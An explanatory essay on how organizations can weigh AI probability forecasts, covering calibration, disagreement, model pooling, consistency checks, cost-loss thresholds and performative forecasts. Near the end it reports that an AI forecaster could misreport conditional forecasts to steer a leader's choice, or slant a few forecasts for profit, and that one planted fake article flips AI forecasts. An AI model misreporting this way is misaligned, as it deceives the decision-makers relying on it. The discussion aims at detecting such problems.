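Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so answers it was unsure of began with an expression of doubt. People's confidence became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were weak by today's standards, but the problem could easily persist in newer ones. A 60% forecast may seem firmer with three pages of analysis than with two sentences, even if the longer version contains no more evidence.

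*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that language models' arguments for an answer made people rate implausible answers as more plausible, but highly plausible correct answers as less plausible. Long explanations could therefore make people trust a bad forecast too much or a good one too little.

### AI that flags its own errors

Stated confidence is most useful when it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this "metacognitive sensitivity". This sensitivity is a form of discrimination, so an AI can be perfectly calibrated, as Ada was with her port forecasts, and still lack it.

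Li and Steyvers asked 110 people which of four colours was most common in a moving field of dots. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 rounds. The second column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means the confidence was uninformative.

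| AI's accuracy | Right answer had more confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People did much better with the AI in the last row than with the one in the first, although it was less accurate. The best policy is to follow the AI when its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is higher than your own. If the AI's confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, this gives:

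combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy on the rest

For the last row, this is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%, if people do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others. They reached 78%, so they used the AI's warnings well. But they saw the correct answer after every round, which let them learn what the AI's confidence meant. A leader who asks for only a few forecasts a year can't learn this way.

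The warnings also help only people who have a better alternative to the AI's forecast. Someone who knows nothing about the question should follow the AI even when its confidence is low, or consult another forecaster.

A probability forecast already shows much of the AI's confidence, since 95% is a much more confident yes than 55%. But a forecast of 50% could come from strong evidence on both sides or from finding no evidence. Running the AI several times on the same question may help distinguish these cases. An organization could record how much the runs disagree on each question and later check whether the forecasts with the most disagreement had the largest errors. If they did, disagreement would be a good reason to give a forecast less weight.

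### AI that declines to answer

An AI could also say nothing when it has no useful estimate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's willingness to take the advice they do get. In the preregistered experiment, 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, giving their own answer to each before seeing the AI's. The AI advised one group on every decision. It told the other group that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then gave no advice on two of the decisions.

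The researchers then measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it. The 30% who rated their own financial skills highest accepted it 38% of the time from the AI that always advised and 53% of the time from the selective one. Everyone else accepted it 73% and 68% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice, because their acceptance fell over time with the AI that always advised but not with the selective one. They also reported less mental effort with the selective AI, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

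The experiment doesn't show whether people benefit from an AI that stays silent when it is likely to be wrong, because all the advice was sound and the researchers withheld it at random. When the selective AI was silent, the other AI recommended a second good option, which was often no help to someone who had already chosen well. The result may therefore reflect how experts react to superfluous advice more than the effect of silence.

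An AI that declines hard questions is also scored mostly on easy ones, which makes it look more accurate than it is. A buyer should ask how many questions the system declined and score each of them as if it had forecast the base rate.

### Does the explanation show what produced the number?

An explanation can be clear and convincing without describing how the AI reached its answer. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation makes sense to people, whether it helps them, and whether it is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what the model did. Sun examines highlighted text, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that no single form is enough for every purpose.

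More faithful explanations aren't necessarily more useful. Sun helped develop a method for making written explanations more faithful. It finds the passages of evidence whose agreement or conflict most affected the model's certainty, and tells the model to describe that effect. Warren's fact-checking experiment, part of the thesis, compared these explanations with ordinary ones and found no significant difference in how people used the AI's verdicts. Some participants found the new explanations contradictory and confusing.

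Steyvers and colleagues recorded each multiple-choice answer before asking the model to explain it, so the explanations can't have produced the answers. AI forecasters often reason before giving a number, but the final forecast may still not come from that reasoning. If a system averages ten runs and then pushes the result away from 50%, no single run's explanation accounts for the number. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, only one run noticed the hand-edited map images, and its reasoning would have been a poor explanation of the average of 57%.

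An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the AI reached its forecast, can still contain true and useful facts. If it cites a court filing the reader had missed, the filing matters whether or not it affected the forecast. But a purchasing director can't rely on such an explanation to learn whether the forecast already accounts for a flooded factory.

Testing whether a forecast took a piece of information into account is safer than relying on the AI's written explanation. Researchers often measure how much a piece of information matters to a model by removing or changing it and seeing how much the output changes. The director can similarly run the forecast several times with a report of the flood and several times without. If the average is 40% both ways, the AI had either already found the flood or gave it no weight, and the director can ask which. If the average rises from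 40% to 65% with the report, the original forecast probably left the flood out.

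## What does disagreement reveal about a forecast?

A second opinion can show a leader, before the outcome is known, that a forecast is less reliable than usual. Suppose a manager is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they agree on 62 and are both right on 56 of those. On the other 38, the AI is right 24 times and the manager 14 times.

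When the manager and the AI agree, their answer is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only 63% of the time and the manager 37%. The manager should still side with the AI, but with much less confidence than the AI's usual 80% accuracy would suggest.

The figures change if the two tend to make the same mistakes:

| How their errors are related | How often they disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
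|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 38% | 63% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.49 | 20% | 75% | 81% |
| Manager shares all the AI's mistakes | 10% | 100% | 78% |

In the last row, the manager gets wrong every question the AI gets wrong, plus ten more. So whenever the two disagree, the AI is right. When they agree, the AI is slightly less likely to be right than it is overall, because all its mistakes are on questions where they agree.

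### Should equals split the difference?

Philosophers call it "peer disagreement" when two equally reliable people with the same evidence reach different conclusions. Elga defends the "equal weight view", which says that when an adviser disagrees with you, you should go by the chance you would have given yourself of being right in such a disagreement before you considered the question. For two equals, that chance is 50%. Elga extends the view to better and worse advisers, and the AI's 63% comes from the same calculation for an adviser with a better record.

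Elga's rule is to judge the adviser's reliability as you would have before considering the question, so that you can't use your own conclusion as evidence against the adviser. Otherwise, Elga argues, you could come to think yourself the better judge just by counting disagreements and assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes. A manager does this by trusting the AI less every time it gives a surprising answer, before anyone knows the outcome. The rule does allow for the circumstances of a particular disagreement. If the AI's search tool failed, the manager should ask how often the AI is right without it.

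Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving two opinions equal weight can ignore the original evidence. Suppose two analysts read the same file, which supports a 20% chance that a merger will fail. One says 20%, and the other misreads the file and says 80%. Splitting the difference puts both at 50%, regardless of what the file supports. On Kelly's "total evidence view", the file counts along with the two opinions, so both analysts should end up below 50%.

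Kelly is right about what the evidence supports, but the analysts don't know which of them misread it. If the true chance is 20%, moving from 20% to 50% worsens the careful analyst's expected Brier score by 0.09, while moving from 80% to 50% improves the other's by 0.27. An analyst who can't tell which one they are therefore does better, on average, by moving to 50%. But the best response is to reread the file together, because the mistake may be easy to find once they know one of them has made it.

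### Calling in a second person

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI independently answer a yes-or-no question. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

With people who are right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 80% of the time and unrelated errors, the tree is right in three situations:

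- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%.

Overall, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. It uses 1.38 people per question on average, because 38% of questions go to a second person. A majority vote of people, in which a third person decides only if the first two disagree, is right 78.4% of the time and uses an average of 2.42 people per question.

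The tree also beats the AI's 80% accuracy here, because the second person is right on 70% of the disputed questions and the AI on only 63%. But with these people, the AI alone is better once it is right more than about 84.5% of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting.

| Task | Cases | Tree's accuracy compared with a majority vote |
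|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermoscope | 100 | +10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | +8.5 points |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | +7.9 points |
| Predicting rearrest | 1,000 | +2.3 points |
| Geopolitics, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | +10.4 points |
| Geopolitics, ForecastBench | 422 | +4.5 points |

The tree beat the majority vote on every task and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It even beat majority votes of 15 people, but it never beat the machine alone.

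Correlated errors help explain why. In all six datasets, people agreed with one another more often than their accuracy alone would predict, so the second person tended to repeat the first person's mistakes. If the second person copies the first person's answer in half of all cases and decides independently in the rest, the tree's accuracy in the example above falls from 82.6% to 76.3%, below the AI's 80%. The majority vote's accuracy is 72.1%. Copying in about a fifth of cases would be enough to erase the tree's advantage over the AI.

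The geopolitical results also come from comparing AI with human forecasters who were easy to beat. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the AI in the ForecastBench data could see market prices. Berger and colleagues turned every probability into a yes or a no, so a forecast of 51% counted the same as one of 99%.

A company that cares only about accuracy should therefore use the AI alone if the AI is clearly more accurate than its staff. The tree is more useful when a person has to approve every decision, because at least one person always supports the final answer. The second person should answer without seeing the other two answers, and ideally have different sources from the first person.

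### Why AIs make the same mistakes

Asking a second AI is cheaper than asking a second person, but two AIs may be less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers.

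Models from the same company made more similar errors. In a second dataset, models with the same basic architecture did too. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the best model from each of several companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

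Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The tests also measured knowledge, not forecasting.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from older OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as "a single oracle with noise". This probably overstates how much the models share errors, because yes-or-no outcomes inflate the correlation, as they did for people and AI on ForecastBench.

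A shared bias is more worrying, because averaging the forecasts can't remove it. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If three AIs all give a new product a 60% chance of launching on time, all three could still be too optimistic. Comparing their past forecasts with how often such events happened would reveal the bias.

People who consult these models could pick up the same biases. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear sign that the community's forecasts had moved towards the models' errors. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

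### What pooling several AIs gains

For any set of forecasts, a simple identity connects disagreement with the benefit of averaging:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Suppose three AIs give 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which average 0.31. Subtracting the spread of 0.06 gives 0.25, the squared error of the average forecast of 50%. If the AIs had given 48%, 50% and 52%, averaging would have barely reduced the error.

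The average is therefore always at least as accurate as the typical member, but it can be much less accurate than the best one. The AI that said 20%, for example, scored 0.04. The average is more accurate than the best member only if the forecasts differ enough to make up for the others' lower accuracy.

A slightly weaker model can be the most useful addition to a team. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best team used four of the models. Grok 4, from xAI, was third in accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two were nearly interchangeable. The gains are small and the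 study gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking of models may not hold on other questions.

When one forecaster is much better than the rest, combining its forecasts with theirs can reduce accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in forecasting the success of business ventures, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Every combination the researchers tried did worse than Gemini alone, including a team of the top three models, a team of all 20 models, and Gemini paired with the best human.

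Metaculus found a similar limit in FutureEval's spring 2026 season. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, where zero is a tie. Teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear difference between team sizes. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond about ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so larger teams included weaker forecasters, and any new information they brought did not make up for their lower accuracy.

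Combining forecasts from two weaker models can sometimes match a stronger one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 models from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups and tested pairs drawn from each group without its best model. They fitted each pair's weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model, and in all 16 at least one came within 5% of its Brier score.

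These numbers are for the best pair in each group, which a buyer could not have identified in advance. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the best model when their forecasts were combined with fitted weights, compared with only 6% when they were simply averaged. Adding a third model raised the number of successful groups from 11 to 12, and adding a fourth or fifth brought it back to 11. Pooling weaker models therefore makes most sense for an organization that has enough past forecasts to fit the weights but can't use the best model, for instance because its data must stay on its own computers.

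Those past forecasts have to be ones the models made without already knowing the outcomes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from a prediction market, without letting them search the web. Large commercial models seemed to be 35.8% better than small ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Much of the apparent skill probably came from remembering outcomes in the training data, so weighting models by it could favour the wrong ones.

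Douven weighted the models using older questions, and the resulting forecasts were more accurate than any individual model or plain average on 94 newer questions. Douven also searched for a simple formula to imitate a trained combination of the models, and the simplest useful one relied only on how the models disagreed. The pattern of disagreement can therefore contain information that an average discards, although the combined forecasts were still much less accurate than the market's.

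### Do AIs forecast better after a discussion?

People who disagree can compare reasons, and AI systems can do something similar. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and gave a new forecast. The researchers scored each group's median forecast before and after, using the log score (lower is better).

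| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion improved forecasts by about 4% when the models were different, but had no detectable effect when they were copies of one model. Copies probably gain little from discussion because they are likely to share mistaken assumptions. But the evidence is weak, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the one significant result would not be significant after a standard correction.

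The experiment also couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling different facts, because the background information made no significant difference to their forecasts. A survey by Xu and colleagues cites other work in which models that each received different evidence revised their forecasts more, and followed one another less, than models that shared the same evidence. A system that runs several models could therefore have each one research the question separately before seeing the others' conclusions.

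### When an AI disagrees with itself

An AI can also contradict itself, and a leader can check for this without consulting a second forecaster or waiting for the outcome. The leader asks the AI for the probability that an event will happen, then asks a separate instance, which can't see the first answer, for the probability that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%.

Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a factory will open by June and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. If the AI had to bet at those odds, someone could sell it a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the factory opens, and another for 55 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.15, pays out $1 either way, and makes a certain profit of 15 cents. Paleka and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on consistency checks for AI forecasters, measure inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit.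 Other checks use the same idea:

- The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one.
- The chance of both, plus the chance of at least one, must equal the sum of their separate chances.
- Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the forecast.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores, so consistency checks are especially useful for long-range questions, which can't be scored for years. The checks can also improve a forecast slightly. A 55% chance that the factory won't open implies a 45% chance that it will, and averaging this with the original 60% gives 52.5%. By the identity above, this average is more accurate than a random choice between the two answers.

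A large contradiction is good evidence that a forecast is unreliable, but passing the checks is only weak evidence that it is accurate. A forecaster who says 50% for every event and 50% for its opposite passes the first check without knowing anything about the events. A seller can also make any system pass by rescaling its answers to add up to 100%.

### Choosing which cases need two readers

In breast cancer screening, AI can be used to select the mammograms that merit a second opinion. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although the great majority show no cancer. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested a way to reduce the number of readings. An AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read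 every mammogram without AI.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance. If the groups were the same size, these figures imply that screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI group. For every 100 cancers in the comparison group, the AI group had about 21 more found at screening but only three fewer found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have become apparent later, so finding them early may have helped. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

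The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning readers by risk, because the radiologists could also see the AI's score and, in higher-risk images, its marks on suspicious areas. This information may have helped them find more cancers.

A manufacturer that monitors 200 suppliers could use a similar system, with one analyst checking the AI's low-risk forecasts and two checking the high-risk ones. Its weakness is that only one analyst checks a failing supplier that the AI rates as safe. The confirmation tree partly addresses this by adding a second analyst whenever the first disagrees with the AI. To estimate how often the AI and the first analyst both miss a problem, the company could have a second analyst check a random sample of the suppliers that they both consider safe.

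## How should the stakes change the use of a forecast?

A decision depends on how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so deferring to an AI on a probability doesn't mean deferring to it on the decision. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, rejected the forecasts on the grounds that these systems don't answer this kind of question well. But accepting the 1% forecast wouldn't have settled whether to campaign. An unlikely outcome can be worth pursuing if it would be valuable enough and the campaign makes it noticeably more likely.

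*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) describes forecasts that give farmers probabilities and leave the decision to them. Late rain may ruin one farmer and only inconvenience another, so the same forecast can justify different choices.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an electricity company can spend $30 million on flood defences for a power station this year, and a flood would otherwise do $500 million of damage. If the chance of a flood is p, going without defences costs p × $500 million on average. That is more than $30 million when p is above 6%. The general rule is to act when:

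probability > cost of protection ÷ loss that protection prevents

If the defences would prevent only $300 million of the damage, the threshold rises to 10%.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives this "cost-loss" rule for users of weather forecasts. The thresholds in real decisions are often low, such as 3% for protecting drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting roads.

A forecaster's overall score doesn't show how useful its forecasts are at a particular threshold. Richardson describes forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions. Averaged over users with every possible threshold, the forecasts gave only 6% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have given. They gave about 60% for the users they suited best, whose thresholds were near 2%. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) notes that acting on an epidemic model can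 even cost more than relying on historical frequencies. A leader with enough past forecasts should therefore work out what following them would have cost at the leader's own threshold.

### Find the break-even weight first

Say the AI puts the chance of a flood at 4% and the company's advisers put it at 15%. Before arguing about how much weight the AI deserves, the company can find the weight at which its decision would change. With a plain weighted average, this is:

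break-even weight on the AI = (advisers' forecast − threshold) ÷ (advisers' forecast − AI's forecast)

Here the break-even weight is (15 − 6) ÷ (15 − 4), or about 0.82. The company should go without defences only if it would give the AI more weight than that. Log-odds pooling, which gives more influence to forecasts near 0%, lowers the break-even weight to about 0.70.

| Cost of defences | Threshold | Break-even weight, plain average | Break-even weight, log-odds pooling |
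|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | none: buy at any weight | none: buy at any weight |
| $25 million | 5% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| $30 million | 6% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| $50 million | 10% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| $100 million | 20% | none: don't buy at any weight | none: don't buy at any weight |

If the defences cost $30 million and everyone in the room would give the AI a weight between 0.4 and 0.65, they can stop arguing and buy them. In the top and bottom rows, both forecasts are on the same side of the threshold, so no weight changes the choice. (The exception is when the AI and the advisers have separate evidence, because the best combined forecast may then lie outside the range between them.)

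The AI needs so much weight in the 6% case because one possible mistake is much more expensive than the other. If the advisers are right, going without defences costs $75 million on average, which is $45 million more than buying them. If the AI is right, buying them wastes only $10 million.

The calculation also requires a numerical probability from the advisers. At a conference described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

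### When is more information worth paying for?

Information is worth buying only if it could change the decision. Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI's 4% is right and a 40% chance that the advisers' 15% is. Its combined estimate is 8.4%, so without further information it would spend the $30 million.

| What the company could learn | Most it should pay |
|---|---|
| Whether there will be a flood | $27.5 million |
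| Which forecast is right, for certain | $6 million |
| Which forecast is right, from a survey that is correct 80% of the time | $1.2 million |
| Which forecast is right, from a survey that is correct 75% of the time | nothing |

The first row is an upper limit, since nobody can sell perfect foresight. The last survey is worthless because, even if it supported the AI's forecast, the estimate would fall only to 6%, which is still too high to justify going without defences. If the defences cost $10 million, none of the surveys would be worth anything, because the company should buy them whichever forecast is right.

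AI systems could suggest what to investigate, but they are not yet very good at it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models 293 questions from a prediction market and asked them to propose, for each one, a smaller question whose answer would help answer it. For a question about a recession, one candidate was whether investment in AI data centres would stop growing in the next six months. It then measured how far the market price moved when each smaller question was settled. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times.

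This test also measures something slightly different from what a leader needs, because news can be informative without moving the advisers' estimate across the threshold. For example, news that lowered their estimate from 15% to 9% would not on its own bring it below the 6% threshold.

### Do high stakes call for less deference?

An AI's forecast should get as much weight in an important decision as in a small one. If the right weight is 0.6 in a small decision, people who rely more on their own judgement in a large one will make the estimate worse when errors do the most harm.

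If every sum in the flood example were ten times larger, the threshold would still be 6% and the best estimate would still be 8.4%, but knowing for certain which forecast was right would be worth $60 million instead of $6 million. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026) models customers who differ only in how much an error costs them. Customers with more at stake should pay more for a forecast, but all customers should act on the same estimate. High stakes are therefore a good reason to check a forecast more carefully, and the results of that check may be a reason to defer less.

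The case for more caution is strongest when the AI's reliability is in doubt and the harm would be irreversible. Suppose an AI gives a 1% chance that a dam will fail. The dam's owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI has missed something basic, such as a badly recorded repair, in which case the risk would be 11%. The overall chance of failure is then 2%. If strengthening the dam is worthwhile only above 1.5%, the owner's doubt changes the decision from leaving the dam as it is to strengthening it.

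The estimate should include this doubt whatever the stakes, but it would rarely change the decision if the threshold were 20%. It matters most for very low forecasts, because the true probability can be much further above 1% than below it, and a track record can seldom show whether a 1% forecast should have been 2%. If a mistake were reversible, the owner could follow the forecast and correct course later, but a dam failure can't be reversed.

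Severe harm can also lower the threshold. Richardson points out that risk-averse people will pay for protection at lower probabilities than the simple rule implies. If the electricity company has $600 million in capital and regards each halving of it as equally bad, its threshold falls from 6% to 2.9%. It should then buy the defences even if it fully accepts the AI's 4% forecast.

This caution is better applied to the threshold than to the probability. If an analyst raises a forecast from 4% to 8% "to be safe" and the board then applies a cautious threshold, the company has been cautious twice without knowing it.

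### Forecasts that change what they predict

A good score can be misleading when the forecast itself affects the outcome. If an AI predicts that a supplier will probably go bankrupt, and the supplier's customers cancel their orders in response, the supplier may fail because of the forecast, and that failure would improve the AI's score.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people chose five times between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted that they would take two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because more of them did so. Its accuracy did not rise when it always predicted one box.

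Other forecasts prompt actions that make them wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid, in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast of 90% then prevents the wave, and a forecast of 10% lets it happen, so no single probability can be right.

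Their remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each action. The chance of a wave is 0% with distancing and 100% without it, and both forecasts can be right. A leader whose reaction could change the outcome should therefore ask for one forecast per option. But the leader will take only one option, so only one forecast can be scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a forecaster can exploit this by misreporting to influence which action the leader takes. If the forecaster makes one option look hopeless, nobody will try it and find out that the forecast was wrong.

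### When everyone uses the same system

A forecaster that is more accurate for each user can still be worse for the group, because its mistakes affect everyone who relies on it at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of badly misjudging the housing market, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are wrong at once is about 0.16%. If they all switch to one AI with a 5% chance of misjudging the market, each bank's risk halves, but there is now a 5% chance that all ten are wrong at once, a danger no bank would see in the AI's accuracy score.

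The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misprice credit. The bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) add that this could happen even if the firms use different vendors. In April 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reported the bank's view that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

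In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that some fears about shared algorithms are exaggerated. They say that even if every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, a person it rejects may still find work, contrary to what critics often claim, because the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. They add that the number of people without jobs depends mainly on the number of jobs. They take the loss of independent information more seriously. A single system that combines many different algorithms could solve that problem, but they are unsure whether it is practical.

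The reply about hiring works because when one firm rejects a candidate, another can still hire them. It is less reassuring for banks, which can all make the same bad loans at once.

### Slanted forecasts and planted evidence

The companies that provide forecasts may have a stake in what the forecasts say. Harford worries about accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that a firm whose predictions influence people can steer them towards outcomes that profit the firm. Some AI forecasting companies also trade in financial or prediction markets, so they could gain from changing their clients' opinions.

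An overall score would not reveal an occasional slant. Suppose a seller answers 395 of 400 questions honestly, but on the other five it reports 5% when it believes 15%. If 15% is right, this worsens its average Brier score by only about 0.0001, but it could persuade the electricity company to go without flood defences. Astral Codex Ten suggests prediction markets as a check on biased systems. These help only where a market exists, so for other questions a leader needs a second forecaster with different interests.

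Outsiders can also try to sway a forecast by planting false information. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that reading a single fabricated news article reversed most of the AI forecasts that had pointed the other way. Average accuracy barely changed, because the article sometimes pointed to the correct outcome. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that forecasters built on small models gave an article the same weight no matter who had supposedly published it.

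High stakes make attempts to manipulate a forecast more likely, because more people gain from influencing the decision. Before acting, a leader should find out which recent reports the forecast depends on and confirm the important ones with someone who has direct knowledge. If nobody can confirm a report, the leader can rerun the forecast without it and see whether the decision changes.

### Who is responsible?

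The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that algorithms let powerful people avoid blame by saying "It was the algorithm" (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz*, Lawfare podcast). Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the Harvard conference, wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", where a human decides and takes responsibility.

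Before the outcome is known, leaders can write down the probability they used, their threshold for acting and their reasons for both. This record is a more useful safeguard than a human signature, and it also protects leaders from unfair hindsight. If the electricity company buys defences whenever the chance of a flood is 8.4%, the defences will be unnecessary about eleven times in twelve. That isn't evidence of a bad decision, just as a year without a flood wouldn't show that a leader was right to ignore a 15% risk.

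### What a number leaves out

Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the process as well as the answer. Just as someone who has an AI write an essay misses the thinking that drafting requires, a company that asks an AI for a probability may miss the discussion between experts and decision-makers. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization.

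This is a good reason to keep people forecasting, but it doesn't make their numbers more accurate. The electricity company can hold its discussion, record its advisers' estimates and then look at the AI's. Most smaller questions would not have had such a discussion anyway. Astral Codex Ten points out that hiring human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so few institutions do it.

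Véliz argues more broadly, in a conversation published as *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), that organizations should focus on preparing for the future rather than predicting it. Forecasts can give a false sense of security about rare events that nobody saw coming. When Lawfare's interviewer asked why people couldn't do both, Véliz agreed they should. No company can afford to prepare for everything, and the cost-loss rule helps it choose what to prepare for. But the rule covers only dangers that someone has thought to ask about, so there is reason to also keep general reserves, such as spare cash or a second supplier.

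Véliz also criticizes British legal insurers for covering a case only if they think it has at least a 51% chance of winning, because wrongdoers can then block coverage just by making a victory slightly unlikely. The cost-loss rule partly supports this complaint. If a case costs £20,000 to bring and would win £200,000, it is worth bringing at any chance above 10%. Véliz goes further and says that people should sometimes fight for justice with a 1% chance of winning. That claim can't be refuted with a forecast, because it depends on how much justice is worth.

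Véliz accepts forecasts about the weather and whole populations but objects to using them to deny an individual a job or a grant, or to decide a criminal sentence. A more accurate AI wouldn't fully answer this objection. A judge could accept that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending and still think it unjust to punish someone for a crime they haven't committed.
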